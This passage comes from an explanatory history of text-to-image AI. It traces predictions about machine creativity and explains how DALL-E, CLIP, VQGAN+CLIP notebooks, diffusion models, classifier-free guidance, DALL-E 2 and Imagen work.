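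These estimates were about whole jobs. Frey and Osborne asked whether computers could do everything a worker does, and an illustrator also interprets a client's brief, revises drafts and negotiates fees. A program that draws well on request therefore doesn't show that 4.2% was too low for fine artists, although Frey and Osborne reassessed their estimates in 2023. But such a program is strong evidence against the reasoning behind the figure, which treated making the picture as the hard part.

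### Sam Altman in 2014 and 2023

Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, held a similar view in 2014, when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. He told a Wall Street Journal conference that computers and humans were good at very different things. A computer doctor would beat a human one on numbers, he said, but no system was close to being "any good" at cases that needed empathy, creativity or judgement.

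This was correct as a description of 2014. It was a prediction only because Altman suggested that the division of labour was a reason for optimism about jobs, which makes sense only if the division would last a good while. He was also talking about medicine and had not mentioned pictures.

Sam Altman spoke at the same conference again in October 2023. Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, reported his remark that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". Altman said people had generally believed in 2014 that AI would do technical jobs well but would never be a great creative thinker. He added that ten years earlier he would certainly not have predicted GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. He had made a similar point about creative work in his April 2022 post on DALL-E 2.

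Altman conceded less than the headline implies. He attributed the mistake to "people", and Jones pointed out in Fortune that Altman had been one of them. Altman was recalling what everybody thought in 2014 nine years later, and he had an interest in making OpenAI's progress look unexpected. His own words from 2014 are better evidence, and they show that at least one well-informed technology investor held the belief.

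### Whether a computer could be an artist

Other writers asked whether a computer's pictures could count as art, however good they were. Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe, argued in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) that art is made by social agents, so a computer could not be the author of an artwork as people currently understand authorship. He compared AI tools with photography, which many painters feared at first but which later opened up new work for artists. The Harvard philosopher Sean Kelly was more skeptical of computers as artists. In a 2019 essay for MIT Technology Review, he argued that the composer Arnold Schoenberg was a great innovator because people could hear in his music a new vision of how things ought to be, and that producing unfamiliar sounds would not have been enough.

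Neither argument depends on how well a computer can draw. If a program had painted flawless landscapes to order in 2018, Hertzmann could still have said that its users were the artists, and Kelly could have said that flawless landscapes were nothing new. Their essays therefore don't belong with Altman's remark as failed predictions, though people sometimes cite essays like these that way. The dispute over *Edmond de Belamy* was about who deserved the credit, so a better GAN would not have settled it either.

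### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, asked the researchers themselves. In 2016 she emailed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them replied, about one in five. She gave them 32 milestones and asked, among other things, for the year in which AI would have an even chance of reaching each one. She repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the two sets of answers. Some of the median dates were:

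| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 |
| Produce a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 |
| Compose a US Top 40 hit | 2026 | 2029 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 |
| Write a novel that becomes a New York Times best-seller | 2046 | 2032 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |
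| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 |

The 2016 column shows that not everyone expected machines to do routine work first and art last. The typical respondent expected a machine to produce a hit song in the same year that a robot could assemble any Lego set, and about 25 years before a program could match the best students at mathematics. Respondents expected a best-selling novel later than the song, but still before original mathematics. These researchers evidently expected machines to manage some creative tasks well before others.

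None of the 32 milestones in the largest survey of expert opinion concerned making a picture from a written description. The closest was watching a video and then producing a new one of the same scene from another angle, which the 2016 respondents expected by 2026. AlignDRAW, the first network to generate images from captions, was only about a year old when Grace emailed the survey.

Alexander graded the 2016 answers and found that six milestones came earlier than the median predicted date and six came later, as expected from good forecasts. Only one, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range the respondents had been 90% sure of.

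The second survey makes that success look partly accidental. It shows how people arrive at such forecasts, though not what they expected before DALL-E 2, which had already appeared when the respondents answered. They predicted that a computer would win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten champions in 2019. They put five other milestones between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met all five.

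Alexander suspected that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, a few for an easy-sounding task and five to ten for a middling one, whatever the current year was. Over the six years between the surveys, the median date moved back by three years. The wording of the question also made a large difference. The 2016 respondents gave a median of 2061 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when asked the same about every occupation. If Grace had asked them about making pictures from captions, and they had treated it as a middling task, their answer might well have fallen between 2021 and 2026, which would have looked prescient without being much evidence of what they knew.

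### Expecting fast progress, 2020–2021

The people with the best grounds for expecting better pictures soon were those studying scale, meaning the effect of training larger networks on more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improved in a regular way as they grew. That October another OpenAI team, led by Tom Henighan, reported the same regularity in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* for several other kinds of data, including images paired with text. Their results followed a curve of this form:

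L = A·x^(−α) + B

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next piece of a picture or sentence. x is the size of the network or the amount of computing used to train it. A and α describe how fast the loss falls as x grows, and B is the loss that remains however large x gets. If α were 0.2, making x 32 times larger would halve the difference between L and B.

The curve gave people reason to expect that spending more would produce a better text-to-image network. It did not predict what the pictures would look like, because nobody knew what loss corresponded to a convincing photograph. Someone relying on it in 2020 could have been confident that the networks would improve without knowing in which year they would make convincing pictures.

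Others made broader claims. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers, told MIT Technology Review in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". In his 2021 blog post "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman predicted that within a few years computers would be able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast posted online in August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that by 2022 the leading AI companies would all have huge models trained on images and video as well as text. He was right to expect rapid progress with models that handled more than text, but he wrote more about chatbots and propaganda than about illustration.

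Predictions about generating pictures from captions are hard to find, even in works devoted to near-term forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, made eight predictions in October 2021 for the following twelve months. They covered subjects such as chip companies, game-playing agents and image recognition. None was about generating images, although the first DALL-E had been announced nine months earlier. Somebody may well have made an accurate forecast in a talk or a forum post, but if so, it was not widely discussed.

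Optimists also had a poor record, and one of their most conspicuous failures concerned images. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), it had still not replaced a single one. It was not unreasonable in 2021 to discount grand claims about deep learning.

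### Gary Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who had long criticised deep learning, wrote the Nautilus essay. It came out on 10 March 2022, less than four weeks before DALL-E 2, and its title made it stand out among the sceptical statements of that spring.

Marcus argued that deep learning was unreliable because it works by recognising patterns and copes badly with anything unlike its training data. His examples included a self-driving Tesla that failed to recognise a person carrying a stop sign in the road, and a system (CLIP, though he did not name it) that labelled an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. He also described a December 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, in which a program built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

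He then argued that Kaplan's scaling curves were observations that might not hold for ever. He said they also tracked the wrong thing, since predicting the next word well is different from understanding a text. He cited recent work from DeepMind and Google in which bigger language models became more fluent without becoming more truthful or better at common-sense reasoning. He concluded that the field "may" already be running into limits and was "perhaps" near the point of diminishing returns. He recommended hybrid systems that combined neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

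The essay's text is much more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote about language, medicine and driving, and never mentioned image generators, even though OpenAI had announced DALL-E more than a year earlier and published the GLIDE paper in December 2021. His argument also doesn't imply that they would fail. He conceded that deep learning is at its best where rough results will do and mistakes matter little, as in photo tagging. Illustration mostly fits that description too, since a user who gets a flawed picture can ask for another.

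Marcus argued in his essay that neural networks were bad at representing precisely how parts relate to wholes and did poorly with anything unfamiliar. A prompt that places several objects in an unusual arrangement tests both. A reader who applied the essay to text-to-image generators in March 2022 would have expected attractive pictures that often got such arrangements wrong.

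## What did the systems of 2021 already show?

The first DALL-E made attractive pictures with muddled arrangements fourteen months before Marcus's essay. Over the rest of 2021, hobbyists found a cheap way to steer existing image generators with text, and by December researchers had published the methods that led to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Most of this happened in public, but OpenAI did not let outsiders use its best models.

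### DALL-E

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, OpenAI's February 2021 paper on DALL-E, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues asked, "Could dataset size and model size be the limiting factor of current approaches?" To find out, they gathered 250 million image-text pairs from the internet, about 3,000 times as many as the caption networks of 2015 to 2017 had used.

DALL-E is a transformer, so it works on sequences of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. The researchers first trained a separate network to compress pictures into tokens. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 196,608 numbers. The network replaced them with a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 possible symbols, so the transformer had to handle only 1,024 tokens per picture. A decoder turned the grid back into pixels. The compression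 lost some fine detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shopfront, but usually kept the main features.

The researchers then joined each caption, up to 256 tokens long, to the tokens of its picture and trained the transformer to predict every token from the ones before it:

p(t₁, …, t₁₂₈₀) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t₁₂₈₀ | t₁, …, t₁₂₇₉)

The left side is the probability the network assigns to the whole sequence, and each factor on the right is the probability it assigns to one token given the earlier ones. Training raised the probability of the whole sequence for real pairs, with errors on picture tokens counting seven times as much as errors on text. To draw a new picture, the program starts the sequence with the user's caption, and the network assigns each of the 8,192 symbols a probability for the first square of the grid. The program picks a symbol at random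 according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next square until all 1,024 are filled.

Because the picks were random, some attempts came out much better than others, so CLIP ranked the 512 candidates. Ramesh and colleagues found that the system's scores on COCO's everyday scenes improved as the number of candidates rose to 32, and only slightly after that.

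A human preference test also compared DALL-E with DF-GAN, the network with the best earlier scores on COCO. Five judges voted on each pair of pictures. DALL-E's picture won on realism 90.0% of the time and on matching the caption 93.3% of the time, even though DF-GAN had trained on COCO and DALL-E had not trained on its captions. The comparison somewhat favoured DALL-E, because each of its pictures was the one CLIP ranked highest out of 512.

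DALL-E did badly on birds. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, was nearly 40 points higher (worse) than that of the best specialised network. Results up to 2020 had suggested the opposite order, with good pictures of birds coming before good pictures of arbitrary scenes.

OpenAI was open about DALL-E's failures. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, the model sometimes put sweaters on both animals, or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. OpenAI's announcement reported that the success rate fell sharply as a caption named more objects, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures. In a note on one example, preserved in a November 2021 copy of the page, OpenAI observed that adding "professional high quality" before the word "illustration"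 sometimes improved the results. Hobbyists made this kind of trick famous a few months later.

The first reactions to DALL-E were delighted and lighthearted. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2021) called the examples "astonishing" and picked out the baby radish in a tutu walking a dog. The Next Web's *Say hello to OpenAI's DALL-E* (2021) introduced "a GPT-3-powered bot that creates weird images from text", illustrated with a panda wielding a lightsaber. Four days later, The Next Web's *Here's how OpenAI's magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) said that it "makes my jaw drop", but added that some machine-learning demo did so every few months. OpenAI took the economic side more seriously and said it planned to study how models like DALL-E would affect "certain work processes and professions".

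### CLIP

OpenAI published CLIP on the same day and presented it as a tool for recognising what is in a picture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. CLIP treats the two lists as vectors and scales each to length 1. It then multiplies their matching entries and adds the products, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1.

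At each training step, the researchers took 32,768 caption-image pairs and calculated the similarity of every picture to every text, more than a billion combinations. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered the rest. For picture i, the quantity to reduce was

−log( e^(k·s_ii) / Σ_j e^(k·s_ij) )

s_ij is the similarity between picture i and text j, s_ii is the similarity between picture i and its own text, and k is a scaling factor that the network learns. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right text. Radford and colleagues did the same for each text across all the pictures and averaged the two results. They capped k at 100, where small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. For example, if a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to one caption and 0.25 to another, CLIP gives the first a probability of about 99% when choosing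 between the two.

OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement also listed weaknesses. CLIP was barely better than guessing at counting objects, and it read handwritten digits correctly only 88% of the time. Users also sometimes had to try several wordings before it worked well. People soon wanted to use CLIP's scores to guide drawing, but a score that barely reflects the number of objects is a poor guide for drawing exactly three cats.

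CLIP got less attention than DALL-E that week, but Brad Dwyer, quoted in Towards Data Science's *Open AI CLIP*, thought it "may end up being even more consequential". When he tried it on his own photographs, it identified mushroom species fairly well. CLIP did turn out to be more consequential for image generation, though for a reason he did not give.

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP's code and trained weights. It withheld DALL-E's transformer and released only the network that compressed pictures into tokens, which cannot draw from a caption by itself. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a collection for testing models on pictures of food, used public imitations of DALL-E because the original's weights were still unavailable.

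### How hobbyists turned CLIP into a generator

CLIP cannot draw, but a program can calculate how each small change to a picture would raise or lower CLIP's score, just as DeepDream's program did with its network's response. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a mid-2021 history of the scene by the Berkeley researcher Charlie Snell, it took people about a day to work out how to steer an image generator with CLIP. The most prominent of them were Ryan Murdock and Mario Klingemann, the artist whose endless stream of portraits Sotheby's had offered in 2019.

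The recipe that became popular has five steps:

1. Take a list of random numbers, z, and have an existing image generator turn it into a picture.
2. Cut many random crops out of the picture, and flip, tilt or recolour each one a little.
3. Have CLIP convert the crops and the prompt into lists of numbers, and measure the angle between each crop's list and the prompt's.
4. Work out which small change to z would reduce the average angle, and make that change.
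5. Go back to the start with the new z.

In its simplest form, step 4 is

z ← z − η∇L(z)

where L is the average squared angle and η is again the step size. This is DeepDream's formula with two changes. A sentence has replaced the chosen layer, and the program adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so the result stays within the range of pictures that the generator can make. The crops are there because CLIP's verdict on a single image is erratic, and averaging over many variations steadies it.

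Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, repeated the loop 400 times per picture. They also added a term to L:

L = L_CLIP + α × (1/N) × Σ z_i²

The extra term penalises large values among the N numbers in z, and the weight α sets the strength of the penalty. They found that without this term, patches of unwanted texture tended to remain in the picture.

Murdock released his first program, The Big Sleep, within a couple of weeks of CLIP. It used BigGAN as the generator, and its pictures were usually coherent overall, but many of them made little sense. The artist and programmer Katherine Crowson replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, a newer generator, and made her version public in April 2021. Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, who later led the work on Stable Diffusion, had published VQGAN with a colleague in December 2020. Oppenlaender (2024), in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image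 Generation*, writes that The Big Sleep inspired Crowson. Crowson and colleagues credit her with the idea of joining VQGAN to CLIP, and acknowledge that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time without releasing it. They invited him to be a co-author, but he declined.

People shared these programs as notebooks, web pages of code that run on Google's computers through a free service called Colab. A user typed a prompt, pressed a button and watched the picture form. Crowson and colleagues kept memory use below 11 gigabytes so that the method would fit on the graphics cards Google offered for free. They said a picture took under three minutes, but they measured almost 16 minutes on the K80, the card they had in mind for free users, and about three on the much faster V100.

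The method needed no training of its own, and its two networks together had 227 million weights, about a fiftieth of DALL-E's. But it was slow because it did all its work while generating each picture. Crowson and colleagues calculated that minDALL-E, a public imitation of DALL-E that had taken 792 hours to train on a V100, used less computing overall only after about 15,800 pictures.

The notebooks were good at style. A prompt for an astronaut in the style of van Gogh produced a background like *The Starry Night*. When the researchers asked for paintings by six named artists and ran the results through Google's reverse image search, the closest match was always a real painting by that artist. They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures fitted 12 prompts, and VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6 against 2.7 for minDALL-E. This is modest evidence, because the researchers chose the prompts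 themselves and minDALL-E is about a ninth the size of the real DALL-E, which OpenAI had refused to let them study.

### "Unreal engine"

That spring a user on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for building 3D video games. On 31 May 2021 the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki reported that people were calling this the "unreal engine trick". Snell wrote for ML Berkeley that CLIP's training pairs probably included many polished game images with that phrase in the caption, so adding it to a prompt made the pictures look more like those images.

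The trick worked without any change to the networks because CLIP had learned from pictures of every quality, and a plain prompt did not specify which quality the user wanted. Users began adding "trending on artstation", after a website where professional illustrators post their work, and prompts soon grew into long strings of such phrases. The habit continued after the notebooks. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) found "artstation" in more than a fifth of the Stable Diffusion prompts they collected for *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*.

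Snell pointed out that it took several months for anyone to find the phrase. So in early 2021 the notebooks could already make better pictures than anyone was getting from them, and anyone judging them by typical results would have underrated them.

### Diffusion notebooks and phone apps

The loop works with any generator whose input a program can adjust. Less than eight hours after OpenAI released DALL-E's compressor, Murdock was posting art he had made with its decoder and CLIP. During 2021, Crowson and others replaced the GAN with a diffusion model and used CLIP's score to adjust the picture at each denoising step. Disco Diffusion, a notebook by the artist known as Somnai, made this approach popular. Hobbyists were now using diffusion, as most of the next year's generators would, but their diffusion models had not learned from captions and depended on CLIP to connect words with pictures.

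Companies then offered the method through simpler interfaces, so people could use it without knowing about notebooks or CLIP. Crowson and colleagues counted more than a dozen commercial apps and websites that offered VQGAN+CLIP as a service, including NightCafe and the phone apps from Wombo and starryai. By the time they wrote their paper, people had used the method more than 10 million times on the sites they sampled.

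### Replacing what OpenAI had kept

Other groups tried to rebuild DALL-E. In May 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University presented CogView, which had about four billion weights and took prompts in Chinese. According to *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, it used the same design as DALL-E, in which a compressor turned pictures into tokens and a transformer learned to predict text and picture tokens one after another. In November the Russian bank Sber released ruDALL-E, which took prompts in Russian. Gwern, an online writer who collects links about DALL-E, lists a forum thread announcing that the model was open source and another about a version somebody had already retrained.

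Data was harder to replace. OpenAI had not published the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, and Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues wrote in *LAION-400M* (2021) that nobody had released a collection of that size. They built one from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by collecting images whose page code included a text description. They dropped descriptions under five characters and very small image files. Then they used CLIP to measure how well each remaining image matched its text, and removed pairs with a similarity below 0.3, a threshold they had set by inspecting examples. This left 413 million pairs.

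The files contained web addresses and captions, not the pictures themselves. With the group's software, one ordinary computer on a fast connection could download 100 million images in 20 hours. As a check, the researchers trained a small copy of DALL-E on about 7.2 million of the pairs, using one consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. From a few samples, they judged its pictures to be of "sufficient quality". The test was meant to be one that anyone could repeat.

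In 2021, people outside OpenAI used CLIP to steer their image generators and to filter their training data. By releasing CLIP, OpenAI had made it much easier for others to build the kind of image generator it was keeping private.

### December 2021: GLIDE and latent diffusion

Two papers appeared on 20 December. In one, OpenAI presented GLIDE, a diffusion model that had learned directly from captions and could fill in part of an existing picture on request. It had about five billion weights, fewer than half as many as DALL-E. OpenAI kept the full model private and released a much smaller version trained on filtered data that excluded pictures of people. Crowson and colleagues counted 783 million weights in the smaller version, less than a sixth as many as in the full model.

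The small version of GLIDE that OpenAI released, which hobbyists were trying by January 2022, showed how the method worked but gave a poor idea of how good it could get. In the test with 12 prompts, its best setting averaged 3.3, well behind VQGAN+CLIP, and a reader of those figures might have concluded that the hobbyists were ahead of OpenAI. Crowson and colleagues had asked to study the full model, but OpenAI refused, as it had with DALL-E. They complained that the only evidence of either model's performance was the word of OpenAI's employees. The complaint was fair, but it did not show that the full models were worse than OpenAI claimed.

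In the other paper, on latent diffusion, Rombach, Esser and colleagues ran the noise-removing process on a compressed version of the picture, in a latent space. This takes much less computing than working on pixels. They trained their text-to-image model on LAION-400M and published their code and trained models. Eight months later, Stable Diffusion used the same method.

### Who read the signs

Ramesh and colleagues came closest to an official forecast when they suggested, at the end of their DALL-E paper, that scale might be a useful driver of further progress in text-to-image generation. Schuhmann and colleagues acted on a similar belief, since they had little reason to assemble 400 million image-text pairs unless they expected training on them to be useful. Snell wrote in his post that "it really feels like this is just the beginning", and expected prompting to get easier as models grew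 larger. They were all right about the direction of progress, though none predicted a year.

More people had seen the evidence first-hand, though still not many. Crowson and colleagues thanked "thousands of people" who had used their methods and built on them. The 10 million uses on commercial sites must have come from a wider public, but that figure counts uses rather than people. A few more people heard about the scene second-hand. *CLIP Art*, an item by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported on Snell's post, and in August 2021 someone linked to it on the community weblog MetaFilter. One reader of the MetaFilter post, also titled *CLIP Art* (2021), described a friend's pictures as "gorgeous and super creepy".

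Much of what enthusiasts liked about the notebooks was the strangeness, so using them did not necessarily lead anyone to expect photographs on demand. Snell compared CLIP to an alien brain, and Right Click Save's *CLIP Art and the New Aesthetics of AI* describes the "busy, dream-like slickness" that set this work apart from earlier GAN art. Crowson and colleagues wrote that photorealism was not their primary goal. Their paper came out in April 2022, the same month as DALL-E 2.

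## How did the 2022 generators work, and what was new in them?

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion generate images by removing noise, using a version of the method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in June 2020. They differ mainly in how they process the prompt and limit the computation. Midjourney's makers did not describe their system, so outsiders can say little about its design.

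### Adding noise and learning to predict it

The idea behind diffusion models dates from 2015. When Ho, Jain and Abbeel took it up in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), nobody to their knowledge had shown that it could produce high-quality pictures.

Training starts by ruining real pictures. The program rescales every pixel value to lie between −1 and 1. Then, over 1,000 steps, it repeatedly shrinks the values slightly and adds a small random amount to each. A fixed schedule sets how much noise to add: the variance of the noise, β, rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The network learns nothing in this part. Many small random additions have the same effect as a single larger one, so the program can jump straight to any step t:

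x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture and x_t is the noisy one at step t. ε is the noise, a separate random number for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps up to t, so it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With this schedule, the weight on the original picture is about 0.72 at step 250, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000, when nothing recognisable is left. For example, at step 500, a pixel value of 0.5 with a noise value of −1 becomes 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.96 × 1 = −0.82.

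The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

ε_θ is the network's prediction, the double bars with the square give the squared error added up over all the pixel values, and E is the average over training pictures, steps and random draws of noise. The program added the noise itself, so it always knows the right answer.

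Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, because anyone who knows x_t and ε can solve the first equation for x₀. In the example, a network that correctly predicts −1 recovers (−0.82 + 0.96) / 0.28 = 0.5. If it predicts −0.9, it gets 0.16. Late in the schedule, small errors about the noise become large errors about the picture. Many different pictures could also lie behind the same heavy noise, and the network's safest guess is a blurred average of them. The generator therefore starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time:

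x_(t−1) = [ x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

At step 500 this subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise and scales the result up slightly. It then adds fresh noise, z, with strength σ_t, here about 0.1. The fresh noise keeps the picture as noisy as the pictures the network was trained on at that step. The last step adds no noise.

The method worked partly because Ho and colleagues simplified the training objective. The exact theory weights errors differently at different steps, but they got better pictures by ignoring those weights and using the plain squared error above. This shifted the emphasis of training toward heavily noisy pictures, which are harder to clean. On a standard collection of tiny photographs, the change improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17, better than most published systems of any kind. Their 256-pixel pictures of bedrooms and churches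 were about as good as those of a leading GAN.

None of these pictures had captions. Diffusion models mattered for text-to-image work because they could handle varied subjects, whereas GANs had done best with one kind of subject, such as birds or faces. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) made the same observation and added that diffusion models also avoid the unstable training of GANs and their tendency to produce only a few kinds of picture.

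### Classifier-free guidance

To make a diffusion model follow a prompt, researchers train it on caption-image pairs and give it the caption, c, alongside the noisy picture. The model still follows the caption too loosely without a technique called guidance, and Imagen's developers wrote that their system depended critically on it.

In May 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI used a classifier, trained to recognise objects in noisy pictures, to push each step towards the wanted category. This required training an extra network. It also raised the suspicion that the resulting pictures might score well partly by exploiting the quirks of image-recognition networks, because both the inception score and FID rely on such networks.

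Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They had presented a short version at a workshop in 2021. During training, the program replaces the condition, such as a caption, with a blank at random, typically 10% of the time, so the same network learns to predict noise with and without it. To draw a picture, the program asks for both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

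ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

ε(x, ∅) is the prediction without the prompt, ε(x, c) is the prediction with it, and w sets the strength. Suppose that for one pixel value the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. If w is 0, the program uses 0.20 and ignores the prompt. If w is 1, it uses 0.30, which is the network's ordinary prediction. If w is 7.5, it uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far beyond anything the network predicted. The difference of 0.10 is the prompt's contribution, and guidance multiplies it.

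Ho and Salimans tested the method on 128-pixel photographs labelled by category, generating 50,000 pictures for each setting. The table gives their results, with each setting converted to the scale used here, which is one higher than theirs.

| w | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 82 | 7.3 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 421 | 21.5 |

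As w grows, each picture looks more clearly like its category, so the inception score keeps rising. The pictures also become more alike. FID penalises missing variety, so it improves with a little guidance and then gets much worse. With captions, a higher w improves the match to the prompt but eventually produces garish, unnatural colours.

People who want one striking picture can accept much less variety than FID rewards. Rombach and colleagues set w to 10 for their sample pictures and to 1.5 for their test on COCO. The best-known COCO scores for DALL-E 2 and Imagen also come from weak guidance, 1.25 and 1.35 in the networks that draw the basic picture. A generator's published FID is therefore a poor guide to how its pictures look at the settings that produce striking pictures.

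Guidance roughly doubles the computation, because the network runs twice at every step. It also reduces the variety of the images, which Ho and Salimans warned may do harm where the training data already under-represents some kinds of picture.

*Generative Models* (2026), a technical overview, offers a reason why the classifier-free method gives better pictures than the older one. A classifier can get the category right while ignoring most of the picture, whereas a diffusion model has to account for all of it. This would also explain why OpenAI found, with its December 2021 generator GLIDE, that classifier-free guidance worked better for captions than steering by CLIP's score, the method hobbyists used.

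### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 splits the job in two. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, called the first part the prior. It takes the caption and produces an embedding, which is the list of 1,024 numbers that CLIP would assign to a suitable picture. The second part, the decoder, turns the embedding into the picture. In symbols,

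P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

where x is the picture, y the caption and z the embedding. The prior supplies the last factor, and the decoder supplies the one before it. The researchers named the design unCLIP, because the decoder reverses what CLIP does when it reads a picture.

The prior is also a diffusion model, with a billion weights, but it removes noise from the embedding instead of from a picture. It makes two embeddings for each prompt, and the program keeps the one CLIP rates closer to the caption. The first DALL-E made this kind of selection from up to 512 finished pictures.

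The decoder can work without the prior, because CLIP's caption embeddings have the same form as its image embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder caption embeddings directly and got reasonable pictures, but with a worse FID of 16.55, against 7.99 for a small version of the full system. A decoder trained from the start on caption embeddings did much better, at 9.16. When people compared that decoder with the full system, they chose the full system 57% of the time for realism and 53% of the time for matching the caption, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. The prior therefore improved the results, but only modestly.

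The decoder reuses GLIDE's design and has 3.5 billion weights. It draws a picture 64 pixels wide, and two smaller diffusion models enlarge that to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. Better sampling methods cut the number of steps from 1,000 to 250 for the small picture, 27 for the first enlargement and 15 for the second. OpenAI trained the enlarging models on slightly damaged small pictures so that they would learn not to magnify flaws.

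The intermediate embedding helped mainly with variety. When GLIDE draws the same prompt several times with strong guidance, the pictures converge on similar camera angles, colours and sizes. In DALL-E 2 the prior sets these first, and guidance applies only to the decoder. People comparing the two systems judged DALL-E 2's sets of pictures more diverse 70.5% of the time. They judged its pictures more realistic 48.9% of the time, a tie within the margin of error, and a better match to the caption only 45.3% of the time.

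The embedding also allowed new kinds of editing. A user could give the system a picture and get variations on it, or blend two pictures by moving gradually from one embedding to the other. Adding the difference between two captions' embeddings could turn a winter landscape into an autumn one.

Ramesh and colleagues used the decoder to revisit an example Gary Marcus had used against deep learning a month earlier, an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it. For one such photograph, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98%. But when the decoder redrew the photograph from CLIP's embedding, it mostly drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding had kept information about the apple even though CLIP chose the wrong label.

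Those experiments tested the research system. The version the public used in 2022 had a modified design and was trained longer on a larger set of pictures, which OpenAI filtered for beauty and safety. OpenAI's published measurements are therefore only an approximate guide to the product.

### Imagen

Google also generated a small image and then enlarged it, but dropped the prior. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) encoded the prompt with T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text. Its encoder has 4.6 billion weights.

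The researchers gave two reasons for trying T5, a language model trained on plain text. Plain-text collections are far larger than caption collections and contain a much wider range of language. Language models were also much bigger than the text-reading parts of earlier image generators. Google froze T5, leaving its weights unchanged during training, so the program could convert every caption into numbers once, before training began.

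In Google's system, a diffusion model with two billion weights generates a 64-pixel picture, and two others, with 600 million and 400 million, enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. Google trained the enlargers on small pictures with added noise, as OpenAI did, but also gave them the amount of noise as an input. OpenAI had found no benefit in giving its enlargers the caption, while Google found it critical in at least the last stage.

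The main finding was that enlarging the text reader improved both the realism of the pictures and their match to the prompt much more than enlarging the diffusion model did. T5 and CLIP performed about equally well as text readers on ordinary COCO captions, but on 200 harder prompts that Google had compiled, people preferred the pictures made with T5 in all 11 categories. Although Google wrote the test, it was comparing two versions of its own generator, so it had no obvious reason to favour either one.

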